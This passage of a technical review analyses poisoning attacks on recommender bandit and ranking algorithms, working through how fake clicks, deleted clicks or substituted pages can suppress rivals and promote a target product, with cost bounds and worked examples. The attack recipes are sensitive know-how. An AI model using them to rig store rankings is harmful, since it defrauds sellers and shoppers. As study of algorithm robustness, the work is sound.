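The time a product stays hidden grows exponentially with its number of records. For clicks, setting $\delta_0$ to 0.2 means a gap of 0.3. A product with 100 records then stays hidden only until round 55, one with 250 until about round 22,000, and one with 346 until after round one million.

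An empirical reward can't be negative, so the gap in the lemma can't exceed the target's click probability $\mu$. Setting $3\sigma\delta_0$ equal to $\mu$ shows that the product stays hidden for the whole run if it has at least $9\sigma^2\log T/\mu^2$ records. For clicks, this is $2.25\log T/\mu^2$, exactly the earlier count adjusted for the larger bonus.

Zeng and colleagues build two attacks on the lemma. In the simpler one, the attacker waits until the algorithm has chosen a rival product $\log T/\delta_0^2$ times and then adds all the fake records for it at once. If the rival's empirical reward at that point is $r$ and the attacker wants to lower it to $\ell$, this takes

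$$\frac{r-\ell}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2}$$

records without a click. The second attack is for stores that would notice a sudden burst of bad feedback. It splits the same records into small batches with waiting periods in between. Each batch keeps the rival hidden until the next one is due, so the bound on the total number of fake records is the same.

### Whether the guarantee covers clicks

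The theorems for both attacks depend on a condition that the paper calls Assumption 4.3. The lowest possible reward must be no higher than

$$\mu - 3\beta(1) - 3\sigma\delta_0, \quad\text{where}\quad \beta(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Here $\beta(n)$ is an allowance for random error in the average of $n$ real records. For clicks, the lowest reward is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1/2. With ten products and $\delta = 0.05$, $3\beta(1)$ is about 5.4, so the target's click probability would have to be above 5.4. Even with only two products and $\delta$ as high as 0.5, $3\beta(1)$ is 3.4. A probability can't exceed 1, so the assumption can never hold for clicks.

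The result for clicks depends on a weaker condition that Zeng and colleagues mention in the text. When the attacker adds the fake records, the target's empirical reward must exceed $2\beta(n)$ by some fixed margin, where $n$ is now the target's feedback count. The algorithm must therefore already have enough data on the target for a cautious estimate of its click probability to be above zero. This condition can be used in the theorem's proof because the proof starts with the actual feedback counts and only later replaces them with the worst case of a single record.

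The amount of data needed again depends on the click probability. With ten products and $\delta = 0.05$, and before adding any margin, the formula gives about 130 examinations of the target at a click probability of 0.5, about 1,900 at 0.15 and about 152,000 at 0.02. If ten products share a million visitors equally, each gets 100,000, so the guarantee may not take effect within a million visitors for a product with a click probability of 0.02.

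The attack could still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The attacks succeeded in a simulation with yes-or-no rewards based on MovieLens film ratings.

The analysis also assumes that the algorithm gets real feedback on a product only when it shows that product, and this assumption matters more for real stores. Zeng and colleagues point out that real feedback from other sources would dilute the fake records. If real customers keep finding a suppressed product in other ways at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake records at a steady rate too. The total number of fake records would then be proportional to T.

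### Other bandit algorithms

Suppression also works against Thompson sampling, another widely used bandit algorithm, which has no bonus. For each product, it draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the product's average, then shows the product with the highest draw. The distribution narrows as the feedback count rises, so a product with many records and a low average is rarely shown. Zeng and colleagues prove that a suppressed product again stays hidden until about round $\exp(N\delta_0^2)$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The gap has to be larger than for UCB, because the target's draw varies as well. Clicks are also even further from satisfying the theorem's own assumption. With ten products, a million visitors and $\delta = 0.05$, the target's click probability would have to be above 13.

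A more general lemma in the same paper avoids this problem. It covers any algorithm that gives a product only a limited number of further showings, at most $B$, for as long as some other product has a higher average. Let $L$ be a cautious low estimate of the target's click probability and $U$ a cautious high estimate of the rival's. If the algorithm has $N$ real records of the rival, then for clicks the attacker needs more than

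$$\frac{U-L}{L}\,(N+B)$$

fake records without a click. The lemma requires only that $L$ be above zero. It is less precise than the results for specific algorithms, but it covers UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

The ε-greedy algorithm shows the product with the highest average, except that in round $t$ it picks a product at random with probability $\varepsilon_t$. Fake records can keep the rival's average so low that it is shown only in these random picks, but they can't prevent the picks themselves. In the usual version, $\varepsilon_t$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, so the number of random picks over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$. The number of fake records the attacker needs is then also of order $\log T$.

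ε-greedy is harder for Alice to attack than UCB. Zuo proves that her changes must total order log T against ε-greedy, however large each change is, compared with about $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB. Fake users, who can only add clicks and non-clicks, already need order log T records against UCB, so ε-greedy doesn't have the same advantage against them. A store would gain more by showing random products to a fixed share of its visitors, though it would steadily lose clicks. $B$ would then grow in proportion to T, and so would the number of fake records in the formula above.

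### When few customers click on the promoted product

Suppression alone becomes impractical when hardly anyone clicks on the product the attacker wants to promote. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a "warm start", in which the algorithm begins with a log of past data. The attacker can act only before the launch, by adding fake records to the log, and wants UCB to choose the target product in every later round.

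Let $\rho$ be the target's index at the end of the run. Every rival's index must be at most $\rho$. Even a rival with no clicks has a bonus, so it needs at least $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records to stay below the target. If customers click on the target fairly often, $\rho$ is close to the target's click probability $\mu$, and the attacker can rely on suppression. The paper's lower bound on the number of fake records is then of order $K\log T/\mu^2$. In this setting at least, suppression at low click rates requires many fake records, however well the attack is designed.

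As $\mu$ approaches zero, that number grows without limit, and the attacker has to raise $\rho$ with fake clicks on the target. Real customers then dilute those clicks for the rest of the run. Keeping the target's average at $\rho$ when almost no real customer clicks on it takes about $T\rho$ fake clicks. The total number of fake records is therefore about

$$T\rho+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

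A higher $\rho$ makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. The total is smallest at

$$\rho=\left(\frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3},$$

which gives a cost of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng and colleagues prove that no successful attack in this range can do better, and their upper and lower bounds agree even in the leading constant. Two thirds of the fake records go to promoting the target and one third to suppressing its rivals. Near the best value, raising $\rho$ by 1% adds about 1% to the cost of promotion and takes about 2% off the cost of suppression, so the two changes balance only when promotion costs twice as much.

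For ten products and a million rounds, the best $\rho$ is about 0.08. The combined attack then needs about 82,000 fake clicks on the target and 41,000 fake examinations of its rivals without a click, or about 12% of all records. If the target's click probability were 2%, suppression alone would take about 700,000 fake records. With a billion rounds, the combined attack needs about 14 million fake records, or 1.4% of the total. The share falls as the number of rounds grows, but all these attacks are much larger than the one with 1,024 fake visits in the example for Theorem 1.

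Fake clicks keep the target on top for longer when the attacker has also suppressed the better products than they do with self-promotion alone. With every rival's index held at about 0.08, 82,000 fake clicks can keep an almost worthless product on top for the whole run. If the algorithm correctly estimated that half of customers click on a rival, the attacker would need about one fake click for every real visitor.

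The same two-to-one split works against Thompson sampling. Against ε-greedy, half of the fake records go to the target, and the attack needs on the order of $\sqrt{TK\log T}$ fake records in total when the algorithm shows random products less often over time at the usual rate.

These counts apply when the log contains only a small, fixed number of real records for each product and the store trusts all of it. A longer real history would make the averages harder to move, but it would also shrink the rivals' bonuses, which is part of what the attacker uses fake users to do. Zeng and colleagues leave open which effect is larger.

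## How position bias deepens the damage and slows recovery

In the one-slot example behind Theorem 1, real customers never see the suppressed product again. On a longer list, the product may only drop from first place to fourth, where some customers still see it and their clicks can correct its record.

The damage builds up in a loop. Fake users examine a good product without clicking, so its empirical reward falls and the algorithm moves it down the list. Fewer real customers then examine it, so real feedback arrives more slowly. The fake examinations dominate the product's record for longer, which keeps it low on the list. Golrezaei and colleagues describe the outcome as "fewer clicks, and slow recovery".

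The store immediately loses clicks when the product is in a lower position, because some customers leave before they reach the product they would have wanted. It also loses information, because a customer who never sees the product adds nothing to its record. The algorithm can't easily recover that information. In an ordinary bandit problem, it can get more data on an option by choosing it. But in a ranked list, as Golrezaei and colleagues point out, feedback is guaranteed only for the product in first position, because shoppers decide how far down they read.

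### One fake click changes several records

In a cascade, a fake click on the third product also counts as a rejection of the two above it. The click raises the third product's empirical reward and lowers the rewards of the other two.

Suppose three products each have 100 recorded examinations, with 25, 20 and 15 clicks. A fake user clicks on the third product repeatedly, with no real customers in between. After six fake clicks, the third product has 21 clicks from 106 examinations and the second has 20 from 106, so they swap places. After five more, the third product has 26 clicks from 111 examinations and the first has 25 from 111, so the third product moves to the top after 11 fake clicks. If each click had changed only the third product's record, it would have taken at least 14.

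Fake clicks on the promoted product only lower the rewards of products ranked above it, so this side effect shrinks as the product rises and disappears once it reaches the top. To keep lowering the other products' rewards, a fake user then has to read down the list and leave without clicking, which counts against every product on the way, including the promoted one.

### How long recovery takes

Suppose 40% of the shoppers who examine one slot go on to the next. Everyone then examines the top slot, 40% the second, 16% the third and 6.4% the fourth. A good product has a click probability of 0.25, but its record so far consists of 1,000 fake examinations without a click. Its three rivals have click probabilities of 0.15, which the store has estimated correctly. Ignoring bonuses, the product overtakes them after $n$ real examinations, where

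$$\frac{0.25\,n}{1000+n} > 0.15, \quad\text{so}\quad n > 1500.$$

If the store kept the product in the top slot, 1,500 visitors would be enough. In the fourth slot, it takes about 23,400.

The table adds the clicks the store loses in the meantime. It uses the cascade model with an exit probability of about 0.53 after each slot. Of the shoppers who examine a rival, 85% don't click, and 47% of those read on, which gives the 40%.

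| Slot of the good product | Shoppers who examine it | Visitors until it recovers | Clicks lost per 1,000 visitors | Clicks lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 3,750 | 53 | about 200 |
| 3 | 16% | 9,375 | 74 | about 700 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 23,400 | 83 | about 1,940 |

The total loss is almost ten times as large in the fourth slot as in the second, mostly because learning is slower. Recovery takes more than six times as long, while the loss per visitor is only about one and a half times as large.

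In general, a product with $f$ fake non-clicks and a click probability of $\mu$, in a slot that a share $\kappa$ of shoppers examine, overtakes a rival with click probability $\nu$ after about

$$\frac{f\,\nu}{(\mu-\nu)\,\kappa}$$

visitors. Dividing both click probabilities by ten leaves this number unchanged, so the example also works for the low click rates of real stores, although random variation then matters more. Halving the gap between the products roughly doubles the time.

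If the rivals have different click probabilities, the product climbs one slot at a time. Suppose those probabilities are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and keep the same 40% for simplicity. The product needs 667 real examinations to pass the weakest rival, 833 more to pass the next and 2,500 more to reach the top. The first step takes a sixth of the examinations but nearly half of the visitors, about 10,400 out of 21,900, because the product is then in the slot that the fewest shoppers see.

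UCB's bonus can shorten the recovery substantially. If shoppers have examined the rivals about as often as the suppressed product, the bonuses cancel out and the figure of 1,500 still applies. But rivals in higher slots usually have more feedback and therefore smaller bonuses. In the extreme case where their bonuses are negligible, and with a horizon of a million visitors, the suppressed product needs only about 208 real examinations. That takes 208 visitors in the top slot and about 3,250 in the fourth. The bonus speeds up recovery in every slot, but recovery in the fourth still takes almost 16 times as long as in the first.

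### Lower on the page or off it

In a strict cascade, where nobody leaves early, dropping from first to fourth place on a four-slot page costs the store nothing. With one product at 0.25 and three at 0.15, the chance that a visitor clicks on something is

$$1-(0.75)(0.85)^3 = 0.539$$

in any order. The product's seller does lose out. In first place the product gets 250 clicks per 1,000 visitors, and in fourth place about 154, with the difference going to the rivals. Regret doesn't register this, because it counts only the total number of clicks.

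Recovery is also fairly quick in a strict cascade. Kveton and colleagues calculate the chance that a shopper examines a product by multiplying the chances that she rejects each one above it. Three rivals at 0.15 let $0.85^3$, or 61%, of shoppers through to the fourth slot, so the 1,500 examinations take about 2,400 visitors instead of 23,400. With rivals at 0.05, 86% would get there. More shoppers therefore find a suppressed product when the products above it are worse. Recovery in the lower slots is so slow because shoppers leave early.

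The store's losses in a strict cascade come from products that leave the page. If there are four rivals at 0.15 instead of three, they can fill all four slots, and the chance of a click drops to 0.478. The store then loses about 61 clicks per 1,000 visitors, and no real customer examines the missing product.

This loss can last for the rest of the run. With a million visitors, the product's 1,000 fake non-clicks give it an index of 0.118, while each rival's index almost certainly stays above 0.15. By the earlier count, 614 non-clicks would have been enough. With three rivals, the product recovers from the same bad record because it still has the fourth slot, where some shoppers see it.

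When shoppers can leave early, a store loses clicks if a good product drops down the page, because fewer shoppers see it, and the product recovers slowly. If it drops off the page entirely, no shoppers see it and it may never recover.

Kveton and colleagues found that order affects learning in a strict cascade when they reversed their lists. The effect was much smaller with two slots than with eight, with lost clicks falling only from about 1,290 to 1,160, because most shoppers reach the end of a two-slot list anyway. Reversing the list would also help a suppressed product that was still on the page, since it would move to the top. But if half of the shoppers leave after the first slot, the store would lose clicks from everyone who saw a bad product there and left.

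### When the store doesn't know where shoppers stopped

So far, this report has assumed that the store knows which products each shopper examined. CascadeUCB uses only clicks, and it counts a visit without a click as a rejection of the whole list. This is correct in a strict cascade, but wrong if the shopper left after the first slot.

In the four-slot example with early exits, suppose the good product is in fourth place, below three rivals with click probabilities of 15%. Only 6.4% of visitors examine it, and 1.6% click on it. The algorithm counts it as examined whenever the visitor clicks nothing above it, which happens in 76.6% of visits. Its empirical reward therefore settles at about 0.016/0.766, or 2%, although its click probability when examined is 25%. The top product's estimate is correct at 15%. More visits only shrink the bonuses, so the good product stays below its rivals even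 after real feedback far outnumbers the fake records. An unlucky start could have the same result without any fake users.

Kveton and colleagues tested CascadeKL-UCB, the list version of KL-UCB, on simulated shoppers who could leave early, using 16 products and four slots. In some runs, a shopper who wasn't satisfied with a product went on to the next with probability 0.7. Regret still levelled off within 100,000 visitors. But the four best products all had the same click probability, so the algorithm only had to find which four belonged on the page. The test didn't show whether the algorithm could put unequal products in the right order, and it included no fake users.

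A store can avoid these false rejections if it sees how far people scroll. Golrezaei and colleagues assume it does. *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth* (2026) makes a similar assumption for carousels, the rows of items that users swipe through, and explicitly excludes from the feedback any positions the user didn't reach. The estimate for a low-ranked product is then right on average, but it still improves only as fast as people reach the product.

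### Correcting for position bias

The position-based model avoids false rejections even if the store can't see how far people scroll. It counts 10,000 showings in the fourth slot as 640 examinations, so a product with 160 clicks from those showings gets the correct estimate of 0.25.

The estimate is still less precise than one from the top slot. According to Lagrée and colleagues, after $N$ showings in a slot with examination probability $\kappa$, the estimate of a click probability $\theta$ has variance

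$$\frac{\theta(1-\kappa\theta)}{\kappa N}.$$

Estimating $\theta = 0.25$ with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,875 visitors for a product in the top slot and about 38,400 for one in the fourth. If the store could see which shoppers examined the fourth slot, it would need about 29,300. It needs the other 9,100 or so because it can't tell whether a shopper rejected the product or never looked. The rest of the increase over the top slot arises because most shoppers never reach the fourth, and no formula applied to the clicks can change that.

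Lagrée and colleagues' algorithm, PBM-UCB, allows for this uncertainty with a larger bonus. In round $t$, the bonus is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\tilde N}\sqrt{\frac{N\log t}{2}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the store has shown the product and $\tilde N$ is the corrected number of examinations. Each showing in the fourth slot adds 1 to $N$ but only 0.064 to $\tilde N$, so the bonus of a demoted product can actually grow for a while.

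This helps a suppressed product. Suppose fake users examined it 1,000 times in the top slot without clicking, and take $\log t$ at its value for a million visitors. Its bonus is 0.083. If the product then goes to the fourth slot, its index passes 0.15 after about 1,800 more visitors, and more than four fifths of that index is bonus. It can then overtake a rival with an index of 0.15 and a negligible bonus. The algorithm still has very little information about the product when it moves it up to a slot where more people will examine it. A bad product in the same situation would also move up, which would hurt the store.

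Fake users could also exploit the correction. Suppose the store has shown a product 1,000 times in the fourth slot and received 16 clicks, which gives an estimate of 0.25. Ten fake clicks raise the estimate to 0.40. A product with 250 clicks from 1,000 showings in the top slot has the same initial estimate, but ten fake clicks would raise it only to 0.26. The algorithm gives clicks in low slots, including fake ones, more weight because real clicks are rare there.

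The store must also know the examination probabilities. Gauthier, Gaudel and Fromont (2020), in *Position-Based Multiple-Play Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, call them "very difficult to obtain" and propose an algorithm that doesn't need them as input. The usual way to measure them is to swap items at random for some real users and see how the clicks change. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) notes that this may not always be feasible.

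Without them, the clicks may not determine the answer. A click rate of 1.6% in the fourth slot fits a good product that 6.4% of shoppers examine (0.064 × 0.25), but it equally fits a poor product that 32% examine (0.32 × 0.05). *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) makes the same point about the position-based model in general and criticizes existing methods for giving a single estimate without indicating how reliable it is. Its own method gives a probability distribution for each product's relevance and each slot's examination probability. A store could use these distributions to see which low estimates rest on little evidence, but it would still have to collect more.

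More data doesn't fix a wrong examination probability either. If the store believes that 8% of shoppers examine the fourth slot when the true figure is 6.4%, its estimate for the good product converges to 0.20 instead of 0.25. The position-based model also assumes that a slot affects all products in the same way. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) covers this case, where a store can pool what it learns about a product across positions. It also covers a more general case where the effect of a position depends on the product, so the algorithm has to learn about each combination of product and position.

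### Products that nobody can see

Position corrections can't help a product that is off the page. Inverse propensity scoring, a common correction for logged clicks, divides each click by the chance that the shopper examined that slot, so a click in a slot that 40% of shoppers examine counts as 2.5 clicks. But a product that is off the page gets no clicks to scale up.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, call this "item selection bias" to distinguish it from position bias. In their example, a store alternates between two lists. One of two equally relevant items appears in both lists, and the other in only one. Dividing clicks by each slot's examination probability still makes the second item look worse, because the method treats its absence from the other list as a lack of clicks.

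They divide each click by the chance that a shopper examines the item, across all the lists the store might show. If an item is on the page for one visitor in ten, in a slot that 40% examine, the chance is 4% and each click counts as 25. They prove that this removes the bias as long as every relevant item has some chance of appearing where people look. In their experiments, rankings learned from clicks on the top five results were as good as those learned from clicks on the full list.

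UCB doesn't meet that condition, because a suppressed product below the cutoff has no chance of appearing until the indices change. To meet it, a store would have to show some products at random, or by a rule that doesn't depend on their current index.

Lagrée and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that accounts for the slot in which a doubtful product is tested. A high slot gives more information per visitor, but an inferior product there displaces better ones and loses more clicks. In their simulated example, visitors examine the three slots with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five products have click probabilities from 0.45 down to 0.05. By their formulas, testing the fourth-best product in the top slot gives about 3.5 times as much information per visitor as testing it in the third, but loses six times as many clicks, so the third slot is the better choice. If the products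 already on the page were almost equally good, moving them down a slot would lose few clicks, and the store would do better to test the doubtful product at the top.

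## Attacks on whole ranked lists

An attacker who wants to get one product onto a store's page faces problems that don't arise when the page has a single slot. Real customers keep clicking on the other K − 1 products on a page with K slots. Each product's record also depends partly on what shoppers did with the products above it. To make altered clicks look genuine, the attacker has to know how shoppers read the list, and she may not know this.

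Three studies from 2023 deal with these problems. All of them assume that the attacker can tamper with real customers' visits, which fake users cannot do.

### Deleting real clicks

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attack PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*. (Jinhang Zuo, the lead author, is not the Zuo behind the earlier attacks on single-choice UCB.) Their attacker sees every list and every real click, and can turn a click into a non-click or the reverse before the store records it. She succeeds if the share of visits where the target product is missing from the page and the share of clicks she changes both approach zero as visits accumulate.

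Jun and colleagues' attack keeps each rival's average below the target's by subtracting whatever amount is needed, but a click is recorded as 0 or 1, so the attacker can change it by at most one. Suppose a rival has 10 clicks from 100 recorded examinations, and a cautiously low estimate of the target's click probability is also 10%. Some customers then pass over the target, and the estimate falls to 8%. To match it, the attacker would have to remove two clicks from the rival's record, but the current visitor made at most one. Zuo and colleagues' attack keeps using the old 10% until changing a single visit is enough to reach the new figure. The number of changed clicks is still of order $\log T$.

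The attacker chooses a margin, $\Delta_0$, by which each rival must trail the target. The theorems set no upper limit on this margin, but one is necessary because an empirical reward can't go below zero. If customers click on the target 5% of the time, no amount of deletion can put a rival 10 percentage points behind it.

On a list, the attacker also picks K − 1 companions for the target at random and deletes clicks only on products outside this group. With $L$ products in total, and $\kappa_K$ for the share of shoppers who examine the last slot, PBM-UCB then leaves the target off the page in at most

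$$(L-K)\,\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\kappa_K^2\Delta_0^2}\,\log T$$

visits, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the algorithm's bonus. Take ten products, four slots, a million visitors, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta_0 = 0.1$. If 85% of shoppers examine the last slot, the bound is about 6,300 visits. If only 6.4% do, as on the four-slot page in the previous section, it is 1.1 million, more than the total number of visitors, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

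In a cascade, deleting a click can backfire. Suppose a shopper clicks on a rival in first place, with the target in second. If the attacker simply deletes the click, the store concludes that the shopper read the whole list and rejected the target too. She therefore moves the click down to the first product in her group below the rival, if there is one. The bound for CascadeUCB is

$$(L-K)\,\frac{12}{p^*\Delta_0^2}\,\log T.$$

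Zuo and colleagues define $p^*$ as the product of the K − 1 highest click probabilities, apparently by mistake. Their proof compares lists that differ in one product, which matters only if the shopper clicks none of the others, so $p^*$ should be the product of the probabilities of *not* clicking. If the three highest click probabilities on a four-slot page are all 0.15, the printed $p^*$ is 0.003 and the corrected one is 0.61. For the same ten products and million visitors, the corrected bound is about 162,000 visits without the target, while the printed one is in the tens of millions.

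They also give an attack that doesn't depend on the ranking algorithm, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. She does need to know which patterns of clicks the click model allows. She deletes a random share of the clicks on each product outside her group, which consists of the target and its companions, so that the product's click rate appears no higher than the lowest in the group. If the outside product's rate is 20% and the lowest in the group is 5%, she deletes at least three-quarters of its clicks. The store's data then look like those of a store where the target and its companions are the best products. Any algorithm that would show inferior products in only order $\log T$ visits soon stops showing the outside products, so she has few clicks to delete.

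The experiments in the main text use PBM-UCB and 100,000 visits, with 16 simulated products in one test and 100 films from MovieLens in the other. Deleting all clicks outside the group worked about as well as the designed attack, which required 50% less click manipulation in the first test and 40% less in the second. Deleting clicks on everything except the target failed, even though the number of deleted clicks grew in proportion to T. It kept growing because other products always fill the remaining slots and continue to receive clicks.

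Fake users can't delete clicks, so to cause the same drop from 20% to 5% they would have to add three rejections for each time a real user examined the product, while it was still on the page.

### Changing what shoppers see

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the page instead of the clicks, so the attacker doesn't need to know the click model. The paper suggests that malware in a browser extension could make these changes.

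The attacker first adds 2K − 1 unattractive products to the store's catalogue. She wants the store to list the target first, with K − 1 of these products below it. Whenever the store picks a product outside this list, the attacker shows the shopper one of the remaining, even less attractive products instead. The shopper ignores it, and the store records a rejection of the product it meant to show. Because the shopper responds genuinely to the products on display, the response fits whatever click model applies.

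Wang and colleagues prove that this attack works on any "no-regret ranker". If $R(T)$ is the ranker's regret in the altered store and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest loss from showing a wrong list, the attacker replaces at most $K R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ products. The attacker therefore needs fewer replacements against a ranker that learns faster. Their definition of "no-regret" is narrower than usual because it requires the ranker to settle on a single best order. CascadeUCB doesn't have to do this, since every order is equally good in a strict cascade, so the paper covers it in a separate theorem.

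In simulations with 50 products and five slots, the attack put the target on top under every ranker tested, but the time it took varied widely. Under the position-based model, TopRank settled on the target after almost 500 rounds, while BatchRank took around 60,000. These results do not apply to fake users, because fake users cannot control what a real customer sees.

### Rankers that don't revisit their decisions

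BatchRank and TopRank are natural targets because they work under many click models. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* introduced BatchRank as the first ranker with guarantees for a broad class of click models that includes the cascade and position-based models. BatchRank starts with all products in one group and shows them equally often. Once the data clearly separate the better products from the rest, it splits the group and always ranks the better products higher from then on. TopRank compares products in pairs. When it has enough evidence that one product is better than another, it records this and arranges the products in blocks consistent with all the recorded comparisons.

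Wang and colleagues attack both with a strategy they call attack-then-quit. For an initial period, the attacker makes every visit show a click on the target if it is on the page and no click on anything else, then leaves. With a million visitors, BatchRank makes its first comparison after showing each product about 221 times. By then the target has been clicked every time it was shown, and BatchRank's upper estimate for every other product is about 9%. BatchRank therefore puts the target alone in the top group for the rest of the run.

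This takes $16L\log T$ visits, or about 11,000 with 50 products. For TopRank, the theorem's formula gives about 4,100 visits with 50 products and five slots. Wang and colleagues say this number is of order $(L/K)\log T$, but their formula grows with the square of $L/K$ when the page shows only a small part of the catalogue. With 500 products, the formula gives about 313,000 visits.

In the paper, the attacker overwrites the feedback of whoever visits during this period, but fake users could produce the same feedback themselves if they made all of the early visits. The attack could still work if some of the early visitors were real customers. Suppose real customers click on a rival 20% of the time and on the target 5% of the time, and everyone examines both. If a share $f$ of visitors are fake users who click only on the target, the recorded click rates are $0.2(1-f)$ for the rival and $f+0.05(1-f)$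 for the target, so the target leads once $f$ exceeds 13%. BatchRank takes longer to confirm a small lead, so the fake users would have to keep clicking until it split the group.

UCB rankers withstand simple versions of this attack. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues deleted all clicks on other products and added clicks on the target, each for about 2,000 rounds. Neither method kept the target on top under CascadeUCB, CascadeKL-UCB or PBM-UCB. With 50 products and five slots, each of the other products is examined at most about 200 times on average in 2,000 rounds. In the paper's version of CascadeUCB, a product with 200 examinations and no clicks still has an index of almost 0.6, which rises while the product is off the page.

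### Which lists an attacker can impose

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines when an attack is possible. A combinatorial bandit chooses a set of options each round and gets feedback on each one, as a store does with a list of products. The attacker sees the real feedback and can change it. As a share of T, the total number of rounds, the attacker's budget must shrink toward zero as T grows. The number of rounds before the attack works also can't grow exponentially with the number of products.

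Let $r_S(\mu)$ be the expected reward of list $S$ when the click probabilities are $\mu$, and let $\mu_S$ be the same probabilities with a zero for every product on which $S$ gives no feedback. The gap of $S$ is

$$\Delta_S = r_S(\mu) - \max_{S'\neq S} r_{S'}(\mu_S).$$

If the gap is positive, the attacker can impose $S$. If it is negative, she can't. (A gap of exactly zero depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.)

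The attacker puts zeros only outside the list because a successful attack makes the store show $S$ almost all the time. Real customers then keep providing feedback on the products in $S$, and an attacker with a small budget can't keep falsifying it. Products outside $S$ get feedback only when the store shows them, which is rare, so a small budget is enough to delete every click they get.

In one example, three products have click probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the page follows a strict cascade with two slots. The attacker wants the page to show products two and three.

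| Products on the page | Real chance of a click | Chance if product one appears worthless |
|---|---|---|
| One and two | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| One and three | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Two and three | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The worst pair becomes the best once product one appears worthless. The pair's gap is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, so the attack is possible. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that in a strict cascade, the gap is never negative for any set of products, as long as the attacker doesn't care about their order.

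The condition is stricter if shoppers can leave early, because the order of the products then matters. Suppose half of those who don't click on the first product listed leave. Putting product two above product three gives a 0.24 chance of a click, and no list that includes product one can beat that if product one appears worthless, so the attacker can impose this order. The reverse order gives 0.19, so the gap is 0.19 − 0.24 = −0.05. Both products are still on the page, and real customers keep showing that product two is better. An attacker can therefore push a better product off the page, but can't hold it just below a worse one without many fake users.

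This also clarifies Golrezaei and colleagues' Theorem 1, where product one has a click probability of 1, product two has 1/2, and nobody looks at the second slot. Putting product two first yields no feedback on product one, so the attacker can make product one appear worthless, and the gap is 0.5. If just 1% of the shoppers who pass over the first product look at the second, the gap becomes 0.505 − 1 = −0.495. The attack then eventually fails, but this can take a long time. The number of visitors the theorem requires can grow with a power of $1/p^*$, where $p^*$ is now the smallest chance that a shopper examines a product in a list containing it, which is 0.005 in this example.

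The impossibility half of the result also applies to fake users, because its proof relies only on a limit to how many false observations each product receives. The other half does not apply, because it uses an attack that deletes real clicks, which fake users cannot do.

In experiments with 5,000 MovieLens films, the attack succeeded against three cascade algorithms, including CascadeUCB. It failed on some routing problems, where the learner looks for the shortest path through a network. Each link has a length of at most 1, so the attacker can't make a two-link alternative appear longer than 2. If the corresponding part of the attacker's target path is actually longer than that, the attacker can't make the learner choose that path.

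*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) derives a similar test for linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situations that follow. If the solution to a certain optimization problem is negative, an attacker cannot make the learner follow the target policy almost all the time with total manipulation that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When the attacker doesn't know the click probabilities

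Wang and colleagues can steer any no-regret ranker without knowing its click model. This seems to conflict with Balasubramanian and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on combinatorial bandits are difficult in practice because the attacker usually doesn't know the environment.

The second conclusion rests on a constructed example. A learner can choose any one of $n$ pairs of options or take a fixed payoff that reveals nothing. The attacker would accept any pair, but only one is worth more than the fixed payoff, so only that one has a positive gap. The attack takes little effort if she knows which pair it is, but otherwise she has to get the learner to try one pair after another. The learner has another choice that gives feedback on half of every pair, and the attacker needs this choice to undo the damage from earlier attempts. Each new attempt takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many rounds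 as the last, where $\epsilon$ is a small difference in payoff, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the tenth attempt would take billions of rounds.

A strict cascade has no such trap, because the gap is never negative for any set of products. The attacker can therefore choose the set she wants and delete clicks on the rest without knowing any click probabilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues themselves say that cascading bandits remain mostly attackable in an unknown environment. Wang and colleagues' attacker avoids the trap differently, by accompanying the target with products that she supplies and knows to be worse. The hardness result is therefore about combinatorial bandits in general and gives a store little protection.

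Some rankers have guarantees against manipulation, including the one by Ghaffari and colleagues and those in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025). Such guarantees are possible partly because many of them assume a weaker attacker. Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacker in that literature typically has to commit to her changes before seeing what the algorithm chose. She therefore can't save her budget for the visits in which a rival appears. The other reason is that a ranker built to tolerate a known amount of corruption keeps testing apparently bad products for longer. The attacker has to falsify those tests as well, which can take her over the amount the ranker tolerates.

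### An attack without access to real clicks

*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) describes an attack much closer to one by fake users. A group of people controls the feedback in the first rounds, then stops, and never sees anyone else's clicks. The intended attackers are ordinary people who want to promote socially valuable content that attracts few clicks, but the mathematics is the same for a seller.

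The attack extends the two waves of Theorem 1 to a list. The group first rejects everything, until every product's index is below the click probability of the least attractive product it wants on the page. It then clicks on the products it wants. CascadeUCB counts a visit without a click as a rejection of all K products, so each visit does K times as much damage as it would in a store with one slot. On the other hand, the group has to suppress the whole catalogue. If $w$ is slightly below both $1/K$ and the lowest click probability on the desired page, the first wave takes about

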